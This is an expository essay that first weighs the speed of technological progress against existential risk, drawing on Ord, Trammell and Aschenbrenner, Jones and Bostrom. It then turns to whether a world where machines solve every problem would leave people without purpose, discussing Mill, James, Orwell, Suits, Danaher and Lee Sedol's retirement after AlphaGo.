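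A permanent increase in the speed of progress has larger effects. Suppose people learn to achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. If humanity had a million years left and faster progress brought its end forward in proportion, the future would lose about 9,900 years' worth of average value. But Ord warns that many apparent speed-ups would have happened later anyway, which makes them advancements. Farming, for example, began independently in at least five parts of the world.

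### Whether haste can make people safer

In the endogenous case, an advancement makes every later danger come sooner. Ord notes that a one-year advancement can still be good if it lets humanity avoid the risk that the skipped year would have carried.

Suppose that the next year is worth 1 and carries a 0.1% chance of extinction, and that the rest of the future is worth 10,000 if humanity survives. Skipping the year loses 1 but avoids an expected loss of 10.

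Whether people can skip a danger in this way depends on where it comes from. State risk comes from being in a dangerous situation. For example, each year in a world full of nuclear weapons is another chance for a nuclear war, so leaving that situation sooner lowers the total risk. Transition risk comes from making a change. If a laboratory is going to run an experiment that might destroy the world, the danger is the same whether it runs the experiment this year or next.

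In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster development usually lowers total state risk. They assume that the yearly risk depends on the stage of technology, so the total depends on how dangerous each stage is and how long it lasts. If a stage carries a yearly risk of 0.2% and lasts a century, the chance of surviving it is about 82%. If it lasts 50 years, the chance is about 90%.

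This holds even when the next stage is more dangerous, as long as people would have to go through it anyway. Moving faster improves the chance of long-term survival if the yearly risk eventually falls far enough. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so moving faster does not reduce the chance of survival.

The economists also offer a reason to expect the risk to fall. As people become richer, additional consumption adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose if civilisation ends, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The risk may therefore rise while people are poor and fall once they are rich, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". Economists have described a similar pattern for pollution.

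One simulation assumes that today's risk is about 0.1% a year, the economy grows by 2% a year, and a planner chooses the best safety policy. The chance of long-term survival is then about 65%. A sudden leap forward of ten years raises it by about 0.7 percentage points, even though the yearly risk is still rising at that time.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about policy. In a 2019 forum discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objects that states may build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. If rivalry drives the danger, greater wealth may do little to reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a sufficiently severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result. They also give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. In that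 example, the acceleration reduces a positive chance of long-term survival to zero.

Their results for transition risk are less clear. Without a policy response, the effect of speed depends on whether introducing several technologies at once is more or less dangerous than introducing them one after another. If both are equally dangerous, acceleration does not change the total risk. Good policy can make acceleration safer in some cases, for instance when one safety measure protects against many experiments. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

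If they are right, there is a good case for faster progress even when humanity creates its own greatest dangers. Their case is that progress gives humanity a better chance of having more years, rather than the usual one that it makes each year of life better. Ord says he would be delighted if someone could show that progress lengthens the future, but he does not think people can assume it. He points out that natural events pose little risk of extinction, so progress cannot reduce that risk by much, and that progress seems to have introduced larger risks.

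### How much danger extra growth is worth

When growth does make people less safe, they must decide how much risk to accept for it. The economist Charles Jones studied this choice for artificial intelligence in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper he published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

In the simplest version of Jones's model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of human extinction. He describes the risk figures as made up. Society chooses how many years to use the AI, and the best choice depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value.

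With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, which makes people about 55 times as rich and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. In Jones's main example where additional consumption loses its value faster, so that wellbeing has a ceiling, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not use the AI at all in either case.

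*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model where extinction risk rises with consumption. Planners tolerate very little of this risk when additional consumption loses value faster than under logarithmic utility.

Jones finds an exception when AI also helps people live longer. Much larger extinction risks can then become acceptable, because people are trading one risk of death for another rather than risking their lives for more consumption.

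Jones's figures can also go into the break-even formula, although he built his model for another purpose. He estimates that a year of life for an average American is worth about six times a year's consumption. In the example with a ceiling, this puts current wellbeing, v, at 6 on a scale that stops at 7. Even unlimited wealth would raise v by only a sixth, so a uniform advancement would be a bad bet if the probability of an endogenous end were above about 14%. With logarithmic utility, a 55-fold rise in consumption raises v from 6 to 10, and the break-even probability is 40%.

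Both figures are far below the 90% in the table, but they include only consumption and hold the population constant. Ord thinks there is much more room for improvement. People's best experiences are far better than their average ones, so future lives might be much better if people could have such experiences more often. A future civilisation could also be vastly larger, since the galaxy contains more than 100 billion planets. How much a larger population would add to v depends on one's view of population ethics, which Ord notes is much disputed.

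### Slowing down and stopping

Progress can be worth continuing even if reaching every stage a year sooner is not worthwhile. If humanity stayed at the first level throughout the ten-year future, the total would be 10 instead of 55. Ord says his argument does not directly undermine the view that progress is better than stasis, or the view that people should protect progress if it is fragile.

Stopping could still be better if it prevented a fatal discovery. A society that stayed at level 1 for a century would total 100, more than 55, but only if it survived that long. If the present level of technology carries a permanent 0.1% annual risk of destroying the society, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 37%, and of lasting 5,000 years, below 1%.

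Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore think that permanent stagnation makes catastrophe inevitable when the danger comes from existing technology. They imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. But if all the danger came from new discoveries, stopping would be the safest choice.

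### The cost of delay and the value of safety

Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, under plausible assumptions, delaying very advanced technology causes an extremely large loss. Such technology could allow a huge number of happy people to live throughout the accessible universe, so each year of delay means the loss of lives that would have been worth living.

Even so, Bostrom argues that standard utilitarians should try to maximise the probability that humanity eventually colonises the universe, and that this matters more than how soon it happens.

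Ord's model helps explain why both claims can be true. Bostrom considers a temporary advancement, in which humanity reaches its full size sooner but the stars still burn out at the same time. Each extra year at full size would contain enormous value, but surviving would secure all the years humanity could spend at that size.

Suppose humanity could have a million years, most of them at a high and steady level of value. Ord calculates that a one-year advancement would then be about as valuable as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving near-future dangers. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve. In one of his examples, an intervention raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, which multiplies the expected value of the future by 1.0125. Over a million years, this would be worth about as much as an advancement of 12,500 years.

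The longer the future could be, the stronger the case for safety, because a year is a smaller part of the whole. An advancement could be worth as much as greater safety only in unusual circumstances, such as a future whose final years were far better than its average ones. Bostrom used the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from expanding into space late, but writers on the long-term future now typically use it for the larger loss from failing to expand at all, according to a reference entry titled *astronomical waste*.

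### Advancing some kinds of progress first

Governments choose whether to fund specific things, such as a vaccine, a weapon or a court system, rather than whether to advance everything by a year. Differential progress means advancing some kinds of progress, such as safety or institutions, ahead of others. Ord distinguishes it from advancement because it can change where humanity is going as well as how soon it gets there.

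Better defensive technologies or greater collective wisdom might reduce the risk of extinction. Moral progress might improve the values that guide society before lock-in, the point at which those values become practically impossible to change. The longer the future lasts, the more these benefits are worth, so even a small effect on extinction risk or values could be worth more than reaching every stage sooner.

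Trammell and Aschenbrenner generally favour faster growth, but they accept that choosing between technologies may do more for safety than changing the overall pace. Supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens could reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. A forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's work, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, makes the related suggestion of spending a larger share of resources on safety while keeping growth the same.

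*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a policy of directing effort towards goals other than accelerating science, without trying to slow science down. It suggests that several years of this policy could be quite valuable if transformative AI may come soon. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if people place no value on future generations.

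But the argument for differential progress is uncomfortable for people who favour progress in general, because it can imply that advancing some kinds of progress would make the future worse. Suppose that advancing everything by a year would change the value of the future by −1, and that advancing safety alone would change it by +3. If the effects add up, advancing everything else would change it by −4. Ord recognises that this may be a reason to delay scientific, technological and economic progress while boosting moral and institutional progress.

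It is also hard to know which technologies belong on which side. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* warns that discoveries in one field often lead to unexpected developments in another. Early nuclear physicists might have guessed that their research could produce large explosives, but they learned only later that it would lead to weapons capable of destroying cities. Research that seems harmless or protective today could have similar results.

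That uncertainty weakens the case for broad restrictions more than the case for measures with a clear protective use. Monitoring wastewater, for example, can reveal an outbreak early, whichever laboratory the pathogen came from. A government can pay for that monitoring without deciding whether biology as a whole should move faster or slower.

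## How solved problems can leave people without purpose

If a city catches every outbreak early, the doctors who used to fight epidemics have little work left. Almost everyone would welcome this, including most of the doctors. But a doctor who had built a life around that work might reasonably wonder what to do next, and if all of humanity's problems were solved, everyone would face the same question at once.

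This worry starts from the idea that an activity matters partly because something depends on it. If technology supplies the result without the activity, people can still do the activity, but it loses its point. For example, a village baker gets up at four because his neighbours would otherwise have no bread. Once a machine bakes equally good bread, he can still get up at four to bake, but his neighbours no longer depend on him for bread.

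A simple way to represent this is:

practical point of an activity = value of the result if the person acts − value of the result if the person does not

If the village's bread is worth 10, the baker's work makes a difference of 10 before the machine arrives and 0 afterwards. The village still has bread worth 10, so a count of goods produced would show no loss.

The worry concerns the many activities that people value partly for themselves and partly for their results. A cystic fibrosis patient loses nothing by taking off an airway clearance vest once a drug makes it unnecessary, and someone who bakes purely for fun loses nothing when a machine can do the baking. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, a review of *Deep Utopia*, reports Bostrom's finding that much of what people consider intrinsically valuable has a large instrumental component and becomes less attractive when doing it no longer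 helps.

### The worry before computers

The philosopher John Stuart Mill faced this problem at the age of 20. In his *Autobiography*, he recalls that from 1821, when he first read the reformer Jeremy Bentham, his one aim in life was to reform the world. He thought his happiness was secure because he could always make some progress towards this goal but would never finish. In the autumn of 1826, in a dull and joyless mood, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the changes he hoped for happened instantly, and realized he would not. The goal no longer appealed to him, so he could no longer care about the means, and for months he worked mechanically.

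Mill's answer is weak evidence of how people would feel if their problems were solved. He had stopped enjoying things before he asked himself whether achieving all his reforms would make him happy, and a depressed person might answer no whatever the goal. He believed his teachers had used praise and reward to make him associate pleasure with the public good, and that his habit of analysis had worn the association away. If he was right, he might have felt just as empty with every reform still to be made.

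But Mill also suspected that the flaw lay in life itself. He asked whether people who were all free and physically comfortable would still enjoy life, once their pleasures were "no longer kept up by struggle and privation". He found his answer in 1828 in the poems of William Wordsworth, which showed him a pleasure in nature and shared human feeling that did not depend on struggle. Every improvement in society would make this pleasure richer, so Mill concluded that people could still be happy after the greater evils had gone. By then he had also gone back to working for the public good, so he did not depend on poetry alone.

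Later in the century, the American philosopher William James visited a place where the greater evils seemed to have gone. This was Chautauqua, a lakeside summer assembly in New York State, which he describes in *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899). It had a college, daily lectures, every kind of sport and a chorus of 700 voices, with no poverty, drunkenness, crime or police. James went for a day and was so charmed that he stayed for a week. On leaving, he surprised himself by thinking "Ouf! what a relief!" and longing for something savage to set the balance straight.

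He first decided that Chautauqua lacked intensity and danger. Then, from a train, he saw a workman on the edge of a tall iron structure and realised that he had been judging life as a spectator. Miners, sailors and firemen needed courage every day, and he had overlooked them because he was looking for the kind of heroism found in romances.

James thought that hard labour alone does not make a life significant. He quotes Walter Wyckoff, who had worked on a demolition gang and described its men as living "hard, barren, hopeless lives", with no pride in the work and no sense of achievement. James thought they lacked an ideal. In his view, a life becomes significant when a person combines an ideal with courage and endurance, and people will always have the chance to do this, whatever their social conditions.

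James's relief at leaving is weak evidence of how residents of a utopia would feel. He was a professor on a full salary who could leave when he liked, and someone who had just escaped a violent neighbourhood might have wanted to stay. His conclusion is more useful because it makes danger optional. But the ironworker's courage was useful because somebody had to put up the building. If a machine put it up, there would be no danger to the ironworker and no use for his courage. James quotes a prediction that science may let millions of people live and die without a care, but he does not explain what they would exert themselves for.

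George Orwell argued that people freed from work by machines would find nothing to replace it. In chapter 12 of *The Road to Wigan Pier* (1937), he imagines half a dozen men digging a trench for a water pipe. A machine frees them from digging, so one of them takes up carpentry, but another machine has freed him from that too. Orwell denies that people could retreat from work into play, because the same activity can be work for one person and play for another. A professional pianist may be glad to dig potatoes, and a labourer may want to spend his evenings at the piano. Orwell reasons that since machines exist to save effort, and nearly everything worth doing takes effort, machines could take over any activity.

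Orwell also considers the reply that people could keep their crafts as hobbies. His example is an insurance clerk who makes a table in his spare time, though a factory can already make a better one. The clerk buys ready-planed boards and easy-to-use tools, so the work demands little skill. He could refuse these aids, but Orwell thinks nobody willingly chooses a slow method when a quick one is available, just as a man who lives forty miles from London would not walk there with a loaded mule while a bus passes every ten minutes.

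This is the weakest part of the argument. Plenty of people walk long distances beside roads with good bus services because they want the walk, though Orwell is right that a man who needs to be in London will take the bus. Orwell would call such walking dilettantism, but that complaint about taste does not show that the walkers gain nothing. He was explaining why many sensitive people disliked socialism, which they associated with machines, and he remarked that for this purpose it hardly mattered whether the case against the machine was sound.

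### Shallow and deep redundancy

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom follows Orwell's chain of machines to its end, and separates two stages that Orwell ran together.

In shallow redundancy, the economy no longer needs anyone's paid work. Bostrom considers the resulting loss of purpose "relatively superficial" and thinks a culture of leisure could deal with it by educating people for hobbies, conversation, art, nature and spiritual life. Societies have made only a little progress towards such a culture so far. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom recalls that almost a century ago the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would scarcely need to work after another hundred years of growth. Bostrom estimates that people now work perhaps 25% less and have taken most of the gains from growth as extra consumption.

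A person without a job still has practical reasons to do things, such as getting fit, learning a language, bringing up children or redecorating the house. Bostrom compares such necessities to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together and gives them shape. These reasons also disappear in deep redundancy, where no human effort serves any practical purpose, even for the person who makes it.

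Exercise is the simplest case. Bostrom imagines microscopic robots that condition people's bodies while they sleep. A woman who used to run for her heart can still run, but running will no longer make her heart healthier. If she ran mainly because she liked the morning air, she has lost very little.

Study is harder to replace. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says that to load a skill directly into someone's brain, a machine would have to read the existing connections between brain cells, work out what they encode, calculate how to add the skill without damaging memories or changing the personality too much, and then physically alter perhaps trillions of those connections. He regards this as a task for mature superintelligence, and says that until then reading, thinking and talking remain the best ways to learn.

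If the editing worked, the student would still have the knowledge. A perfectionist such as Hurka, who counts both knowledge and achievement as good in themselves, would see a smaller loss than the word "redundant" suggests. The student would, however, miss the experience of working something out. Bostrom suggests that people with very long lives might choose to leave some mysteries unsolved, like bottles of a rare champagne, because there could be few left.

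Parenting is the most disturbing of the three because it affects somebody else. Cuthbertson, in *AI and the meaning of life*, quotes Bostrom's claim that a superintelligent AI could build a perfect substitute for a parent. People who then insisted on doing the job themselves might be "slightly harming" their child, which would make their effort worse than useless in practical terms. A runner who refuses the microscopic robots disadvantages only herself, and she can reply that she enjoys running. Parents cannot defend themselves so easily, because they would be harming the child for their own enjoyment.

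### What exactly goes missing

The philosophers Thaddeus Metz and Gwen Bradford have developed different accounts of what is missing from these lives.

According to Hammerton's review of *Deep Utopia*, Metz's theory of meaning in life holds that a meaningful life requires an orientation towards the good that actually produces value in the world. Bostrom accepts that life in a deep utopia would not meet this requirement, since people whose effort is entirely redundant cannot produce value.

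Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) concerns a different good. She holds that an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product, and that the person must bring about the product competently rather than by luck. The product need not be valuable in itself, so someone who climbs a mountain has achieved something even if the climb helped nobody.

Suppose one person ends an epidemic by pressing a button, and another spends ten years solving a useless puzzle. If pressing the button was easy, the person who pressed it has produced enormous value without much of an achievement. Solving the puzzle is an achievement, but it involves little of what Metz's theory requires.

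The runner in the solved world is more like the puzzle-solver. If she trains for a marathon with her ordinary body, running it is still difficult and still an achievement. The achievement disappears only if she alters her body so that the distance takes no effort. Orwell's clerk suffers both kinds of loss. Nobody needs his table because the factory makes them, and building it is no longer difficult because the boards come already planed. He could restore the difficulty and satisfy Bradford's conditions by planing his own boards, but still nobody would need the table.

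How badly a solved world fares under Metz's theory depends on what "produces value" means. Suppose a firefighter carries a child out of a burning house while an equally able colleague stands ready to do it. The child would have lived either way, but this firefighter still seems to have saved the child. If producing value works the same way, a human teacher in a solved world produces value when a pupil learns from her, even though a machine could have taught the lesson.

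The baker's formula leads to the opposite conclusion, because under it people get credit only for the difference they make. Many people would want more than the causal reading offers. If the firefighter learned that slightly better colleagues always stood ready, she might start to wonder why she went in. She would also have to consider whether she was putting the child at risk for her own sense of purpose.

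### Whether other goods can make up the loss

Bostrom first replies that lives in a deep utopia could be so rich in other ways that a shortage of meaning would be worth accepting. He told Clearer Thinking that getting rid of the bad things in human and animal life might alone be reason enough to want such a world. It could also offer pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too quickly because they picture drug addicts on dirty mattresses. People could feel pleasure while contemplating beauty, understanding truths or admiring goodness, as in some traditional ideas of heaven. They could also set themselves artificial purposes, as they do in games.

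People in a solved world need not even feel that their lives lack meaning. Astral Codex Ten points out that people often describe a drug experience or a mystical vision as the most meaningful event of their lives, and that a solved world could supply such feelings on demand, just as it could remove boredom. Mill's misery and James's restlessness are therefore poor guides to how people there would feel. The remaining worry is that they might feel their lives were full of meaning and be wrong. A hedonist won't mind, but anyone who takes this worry seriously needs a theory on which meaning or achievement is more than a feeling.

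In his second reply, Bostrom accepts that need but disputes Metz's condition. He argues that a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good is already oriented towards it, and would have better opportunities to appreciate it in a deep utopia than today. He asks why this should not be enough. On his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", a person's life can be meaningful even if they don't actively produce good.

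Ordinary judgements give him some support. Few people would call an old woman's last years meaningless because she can't leave her bed and gets nothing done, if she still loves her grandchildren and delights in music. A follower of Metz can answer that her visitors still gain something from her affection, and that her love grew out of decades of looking after people. A fairer comparison for the solved world would be someone who had admired good things since birth but never had occasion to help anyone. Such a person might be kind in the sense of being ready to help, but would never have had to sacrifice anything to do so. It is much less obvious that this life has enough meaning.

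Hammerton finds Bostrom's theory plausible, but notes that Bostrom does not systematically defend it against its competitors. Hammerton also objects to the idea that pleasure and beauty may make up for lost meaning, because *Deep Utopia* does not explain how to weigh these goods against one another when judging a whole life.

An example with invented numbers shows why the missing account matters. Suppose an ordinary life today scores 5 for enjoyment and 4 for meaning, while a life in the solved world scores 15 for enjoyment and 1 for meaning.

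| How the two goods combine | Life today | Life in the solved world |
|---|---|---|
| Add them | 9 | 16 |
| Multiply them | 20 | 15 |

If the values of pleasure and meaning add together, life in the solved world is far better than ordinary life, and more pleasure can always make up for less meaning. If they multiply, ordinary life is better, and a life with no meaning is worth nothing however pleasant it is. People may also need only a certain amount of meaning, after which more adds little. Bostrom's optimism is justified on the first view, but on the other two it depends on how much meaning remains.

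Hammerton acknowledges that Bostrom might reply that he never intended to go deeply into technical value theory. Bostrom has described the book as an attempt to help readers think for themselves, and says it does not argue for a single thesis. That is a fair defence of the book, but his optimism about compensation still needs support.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that present-day weights are the right ones. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he objects that creatures in any such future would not share the values of a Western academic of the 2020s. He says Bostrom has little to say about honour or having vast numbers of descendants, which people in other civilisations have cared about deeply. Hanson's objection makes it risky to predict whether future people would miss being useful. Even if they didn't miss it, they might still be losing something good for them, though people alive today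 can judge that only by their own values.

### Purposes that need a particular person

The three-step argument holds only if technology can supply the result without the person, and sometimes the person is part of the result. Suppose a man promises a dying friend that he will visit the friend's mother every Sunday. A robot could keep her company, and might be better at it, but its visits would not keep his promise.

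Bostrom says that if one person wants to satisfy another's wishes, and the other wants them to do something themselves, the first person has a real purpose that no machine can fulfil for them. Spencer Greenberg, the host of Clearer Thinking, gives the example of a wedding speech, where friends might feel let down if they learned that the speaker had left it all to an AI, however good the speech was. Bostrom adds that some traditions would not count as continued if robots performed the rituals. He also told Bi that people may still want human priests, prostitutes and politicians, even if machines could match everything they do.

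Such wishes give people a purpose only when there is an independent reason for them. Astral Codex Ten describes one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has somebody to save from sadness, and calls this kind of solution gimmicky. The first person wants the climb only to give the second a purpose, so neither has an independent reason to care about it. In the wedding speech example, the couple do have a reason, because they want to hear what their friend thinks of them. The review also considers a hard-working grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. Only they can fulfil that wish, and she had it for reasons other than keeping them busy.

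According to the review, even religious duties may not last as a source of purpose, although they seem secure because a robot can't fast on a person's behalf. If superintelligent people could work out which religion was true, worship might become as routine as paying taxes, and people who could edit out their own faults would have little to confess.

Friendship gives people purpose only as long as they want one another's company, and they may come to prefer AI companions. Greenberg mentions a friend who would still rather discuss her problems with him than with an AI, but who would rather talk to the AI than to some of her other friends. Bostrom accepts that better artificial companions would remove one way people are useful to each other. Greenberg says he would find much less meaning in talking to a machine that had no experiences. Bostrom suspects that people might stop thinking about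 this once they were used to talking to machines, and adds that some artificial companions might be conscious anyway.

Parents have a stronger case against being replaced than friends who only give good advice. Bostrom told Bi that honouring and continuing an existing relationship has value of its own. Replacing a parent with a better robot would lose that value, even if the robot looked identical and nobody noticed the change. An original painting has the same relational kind of final value. This value gives the parents of a six-year-old a good reason to refuse the robot, and the child, who loves these particular people, has a reason to want them to refuse. The argument is weaker for a newborn, who has hardly any relationship to continue. New parents would have to argue that the relationship they could build is worth the slightly worse care, for the child as well as for them.

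Even a relationship that survives may give people less to do for each other. Mill's depression first lifted when he read a passage in the memoirs of the French writer Jean-François Marmontel, who describes resolving as a boy, after his father's death, to be everything to his family. In a solved world, machines would provide the family's income, meals and protection. The boy could still grieve with his mother and be a brother to the other children, which nobody could do in his place, but machines would already be doing most of what he had resolved to do for them.

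Bostrom expects people in that position to notice reasons for acting that they now overlook. He compares these "quiet values", such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, to stars that are invisible by day. Astral Codex Ten adds that most people today do not transform society either, and are just getting by. That comparison makes the solved world look slightly better than it is, because people who are just getting by still pay the rent, cook for their children and drive their parents to hospital, and somebody would be worse off if they stopped.

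## Whether chosen challenges can replace necessary work

The main reply to the worry about losing purpose is that people can set themselves challenges when they no longer have necessary work, as they already do when they play games. A baker whose bread nobody needs can still try to bake a better loaf than last week's. Whether such challenges are enough depends on what people get from games, and whether they would still get it if they had nothing else to do.

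### What makes something a game

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave the best-known definition of playing a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978). Its short form is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

The longer form explains what makes an obstacle unnecessary. Players have a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Rules forbid the most efficient means, so a golfer may not simply carry the ball to the hole. Players accept these rules because the rules make the activity possible. A surgeon may also follow rules that forbid the quickest method, but she accepts them because they protect her patient, so she isn't playing a game.

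Suits tests the definition with a parable that Mitchell retells in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*. Two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, take up games but find the rules arbitrary and start to cheat. In a chess match, the cheating escalates to fast-drying glue and then a brawl. They decide that the only contest without artificial limits is a fight to the death, and agree to start in the morning. A character called the Voice of Logic then points out that their starting time is itself a rule.

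The generals respect only the obstacles that reality puts in their way, so they can't play games. They would have nothing to do in a solved world, where no such obstacles remain. People could fill such a world with games only if they could take the rules seriously while knowing they were free to ignore them.

### The Grasshopper's Utopia

Suits took his hero from Aesop's fable about a grasshopper that plays all summer and dies in winter because it has stored no food. His Grasshopper imagines a world without winters. In *Envisioning Utopia* (Vossen, 2020), the inhabitants have a telepathic button that meets any need, so nobody has to do one thing to get another. They travel and lie on beaches until they are bored, then turn to games.

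Some of these games are jobs their ancestors did. Because a machine could produce a house at once, anyone who builds one by hand has accepted an unnecessary obstacle, so carpentry fits the definition of a game. Scientific research fits it too, if a computer could supply the answer. The Grasshopper thinks this would be the ideal life, because people would do everything for its own sake.

But Suits doubted that the inhabitants would be content. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, some of them come to think that their lives are "scarcely worth living" if they are merely games. They persuade themselves, and then others, that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers. Eventually they ban the computers. After a while everyone believes that carpentry and science are vital work, and games again fill the gaps between serious tasks.

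The inhabitants in this story have plenty of difficult things to do, so they aren't bored. They are troubled by a belief about what their activities are worth, and better games would not change that belief. Banning machines so that their work is needed again could also hurt people. Some may have to wait for a home if the ban covers machines that build houses, and some may die if it covers machines that provide medical care.

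Scholars disagree about how literally to take the story. Mitchell treats it as an invitation to examine the values that people attach to work and play. In *Utopia and the meaning of life*, Lopez Frias and Gimeno Monfort use Utopia as a heuristic tool to contrast a life guided by instrumental reason with one guided by "ludic", or playful, reason. On either reading, the collapse need not be a forecast, but it still describes a temptation that a society of players would face, because it is pleasant to believe that one's work matters, whether or not it does.

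The philosopher Christopher Yorke argues in *Endless Summer* (2017) that it isn't clear what games people would play. With unlimited time, they would find the winning strategy for simple games such as noughts and crosses. Games of pure chance leave no room for skill, and even chess might become dull after centuries of study. One reply is that people could keep inventing new games, each of which only has to last until its players tire of it. A game also stays interesting as long as its players haven't solved it, even if a machine has. But people in Bostrom's solved world could redesign their own minds, and the cleverer they made themselves, the faster they would use up their games.

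### Danaher's case for withdrawal

Danaher is more confident than Suits that a life of games could go well. In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that society should hasten its end. He also accepts that automation outside work threatens human flourishing because it can, for instance, block achievement and turn people into passive recipients of benefits.

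Danaher considers two responses. In a "Cyborg Utopia", people merge with machines to remain useful. He doubts that this is practical, or as desirable as it first appears. He prefers a "Virtual Utopia", in which people leave the world's problems to machines and spend their time in worlds that technology creates and sustains.

*In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) makes the case for games in more detail. Danaher adds a "triviality" condition to Suits's definition, requiring that the game serve no higher purpose and that its players know this. Winning does not feed anybody or add to human knowledge, but the players' skills, friendships and disappointments are real. The condition rules out the historian Yuval Noah Harari's suggestion that religion and consumerism are already games in which people score points, because believers think that what they are doing is very important.

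Danaher's most persuasive argument concerns craft. A master chess player or furniture maker spends years learning to do something well and takes great satisfaction in it. The need to earn money can spoil this, for example by pushing a furniture maker towards mediocre mass production. If people no longer needed the money, they could give the craft their full attention. Danaher points out that hand-forging a sword is almost a game already, since machines make swords more efficiently and the smith's main practical reason for forging by hand is that someone will pay for it.

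One difficulty is that many crafts get their standards from use. A good table joint holds when people lean on the table. If nobody needed tables, furniture makers might gradually forget why a strong joint was better than a pretty one. But this need not happen, since archers still care about hitting the target centuries after armies gave up the bow. Chess players do not face the problem, because checkmate never had a use outside the game.

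Two further arguments are weaker. The first relies on the philosopher Hannah Arendt's view that the labour of staying alive ranks below free and creative action in front of others. Danaher says that readers who reject this ranking may not be persuaded. The second is a defence of idleness. People who must please employers and customers cannot live entirely as they choose, so a life without those demands could be freer. This is a good argument against compulsory work, but it does not show that people freed from it would find games sufficient.

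Danaher replies to the objection that such a life would be impoverished by arguing that it would contain a different mixture of goods, and that such mixtures are hard to rank. He adds that people may have a duty to withdraw from tasks that machines do better and that human participation would obstruct. For example, if self-driving cars were much safer than human drivers, it would be wrong to insist on driving and endanger others. But this argument concerns what people owe one another, and someone who rightly gives up driving may still miss it.

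In an article for the IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology, Danaher drew on Hurka's account of why games are good. Hurka holds that succeeding at something difficult is valuable in itself, even when the goal is worthless. On that view, people could still achieve things through games after humanity's problems were solved, but games would not preserve the kind of meaning that Metz describes.

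### Goals that people can drop

Bostrom uses the term "artificial purpose" for a goal that someone sets up in order to have something to strive for. Climbing Everest is an example. Astral Codex Ten points out that people in a deep utopia could ask microscopic robots to teleport them to the summit, but that this would be cheating, as taking a helicopter is now. A machine can't achieve the climber's goal for her, because her goal is to reach the summit on foot.

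How much difference the baker makes also depends on how he defines the result. He makes no difference if the result is "a loaf exists", but his work is essential if it is "I baked a good loaf by hand". However, the second definition makes his work essential only because it includes his own effort, and he could just as easily leave that out.

A common objection is that a goal people can drop at will does not bind them. Suppose a woman walking across a continent decides halfway that she never really wanted to reach the other side. If she is right, she has no further reason to walk. A father who wakes at night to feed his baby cannot free himself this way, because the baby will be hungry whatever he wants.

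The objection is too simple as it stands, since people can drop necessary tasks too. Bakers resign, and some fathers leave. But someone else suffers when a father leaves, whereas a walker who stops mainly loses a goal she no longer wants.

A person can make a chosen goal harder to drop by involving other people. A goalkeeper who walks off at half-time lets down ten teammates and spoils the match for everyone, so he has a reason to stay even if he has lost interest. The team could agree to abandon the match, but he cannot decide this for them. Many of people's commitments today are similar. An orchestra could cancel its concert without threatening anyone's survival, but a violinist who skips rehearsals still wrongs the other players.

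People could also make their goals binding by altering themselves or their situation. In a world where human nature is malleable, the walker could have her brain adjusted so that she couldn't lose interest, but then she could no longer reconsider a goal that might be making her miserable. Or she could arrange for nobody to rescue her. Every step would then matter, but only because she would be in real danger. Like the inhabitants of Suits's Utopia who ban the computers, she would have brought back a problem in order to have one to solve.

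The objection still has some force when people lose the desire to pursue anything. During his depression, Mill no longer cared about reforming society, but he went on working mechanically. A person with a baby to feed or a shop to open often keeps going through such a period because others depend on her. A person whose purposes all come from her own enthusiasm may stop doing everything at once, just when activity might help her. Teammates and friends can provide some of the same pressure to keep going, so a solved world would probably suit people with many such ties better than people with few.

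### Go and chess after the machines

Go is an ancient board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee retired in November 2019, aged 36. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told the New York Times that he had stopped enjoying the game.

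Lee's experience is a problem for anyone who expects games to be safe from machines. The rules of Go had not changed, and playing well against another person was as difficult as ever, but he could no longer believe that the best human player was the best player. He has since designed board games, which is roughly what Suits thought people should do to prepare for Utopia.

His successors kept playing and improving. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used a Go program to estimate how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. Human moves became significantly better after programs surpassed people. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and these became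 more likely to be good.

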